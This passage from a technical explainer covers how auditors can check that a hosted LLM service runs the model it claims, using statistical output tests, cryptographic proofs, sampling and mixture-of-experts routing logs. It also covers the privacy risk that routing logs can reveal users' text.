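An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can compare its outputs with those of the service. If both use the same hardware and software that gives repeatable results, one rerun should match exactly. Otherwise, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, the comparison has to be statistical and allow for harmless numerical differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test that needs one call per prompt and is meant to detect lower precision, fine-tuning and replacement of the whole model.

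Small changes to a model are easier to detect if the service provides log-probabilities, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) nevertheless concludes that no software method available to users was reliable against a determined provider. It describes secure hardware that certifies the running code and weights as the most robust option. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have the provider prove cryptographically that it computed a small sample of requests correctly. They tested this on dense and sparse models, and the method reduced throughput by less than 1%.

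The coverage formula also gives the size of such a sample. If a provider uses a cheaper version for 1% of requests, checking 300 requests at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that the cheaper version handled. This assumes that every check is accurate and that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's requests.

### Routing logs as evidence

A routing log lists the experts that ran for each token in each layer. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that is 320 expert numbers per token, or 320 bytes. An auditor can use the log to see how many experts ran, which ones the tests reached and whether supposedly deleted experts are still in use. An auditor with the original weights can also run the same text and compare the routes, allowing for a few differences where router scores are nearly tied.

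Matching routes are only partial proof that the served model is the original. Changes to the experts in the last layer, or to the output table, come too late to affect any router. A dishonest operator could also produce a matching log by running the original model separately. And a log of routes doesn't record what each expert contributed to the answer.

Routing logs also expose users' text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to reconstruct text from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. It recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the expert choices carry up to 206 bits per token, while identifying a token from the model's vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits. They used logs from all 24 layers and did not test long texts or other models. Adding random errors to the logs reduced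 recovery but did not prevent it. They advise operators to protect routing logs as strictly as the text itself.

Removing the text from a log therefore doesn't make it anonymous. Even the number of tokens sent to each expert for a single prompt can reveal information about the prompt. The classifier in *RouteScan* used estimates of these counts to detect harmful requests. Operators should give auditors full logs only for the auditors' own test prompts. For real traffic, they should instead provide counts added up over many users.

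| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Is the service running the stated model? | The public service and a trusted copy, preferably with log-probabilities |
| Which settings and experts are in use? | The configuration, file hashes and a way to confirm what the service loaded |
| Did the tests reach every expert? | Full routing logs for the auditor's own prompts |
| Do users reach experts that the tests missed? | Counts per expert, added up over many users |

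*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many verification methods rely on internal data that hosted services do not provide. With an open-weight model, auditors can produce the logs for the third question on their own copy if they know the host's settings. The second and fourth questions still require the host's cooperation. For a closed model, an outside auditor depends on the developer for everything except the public service's answers.
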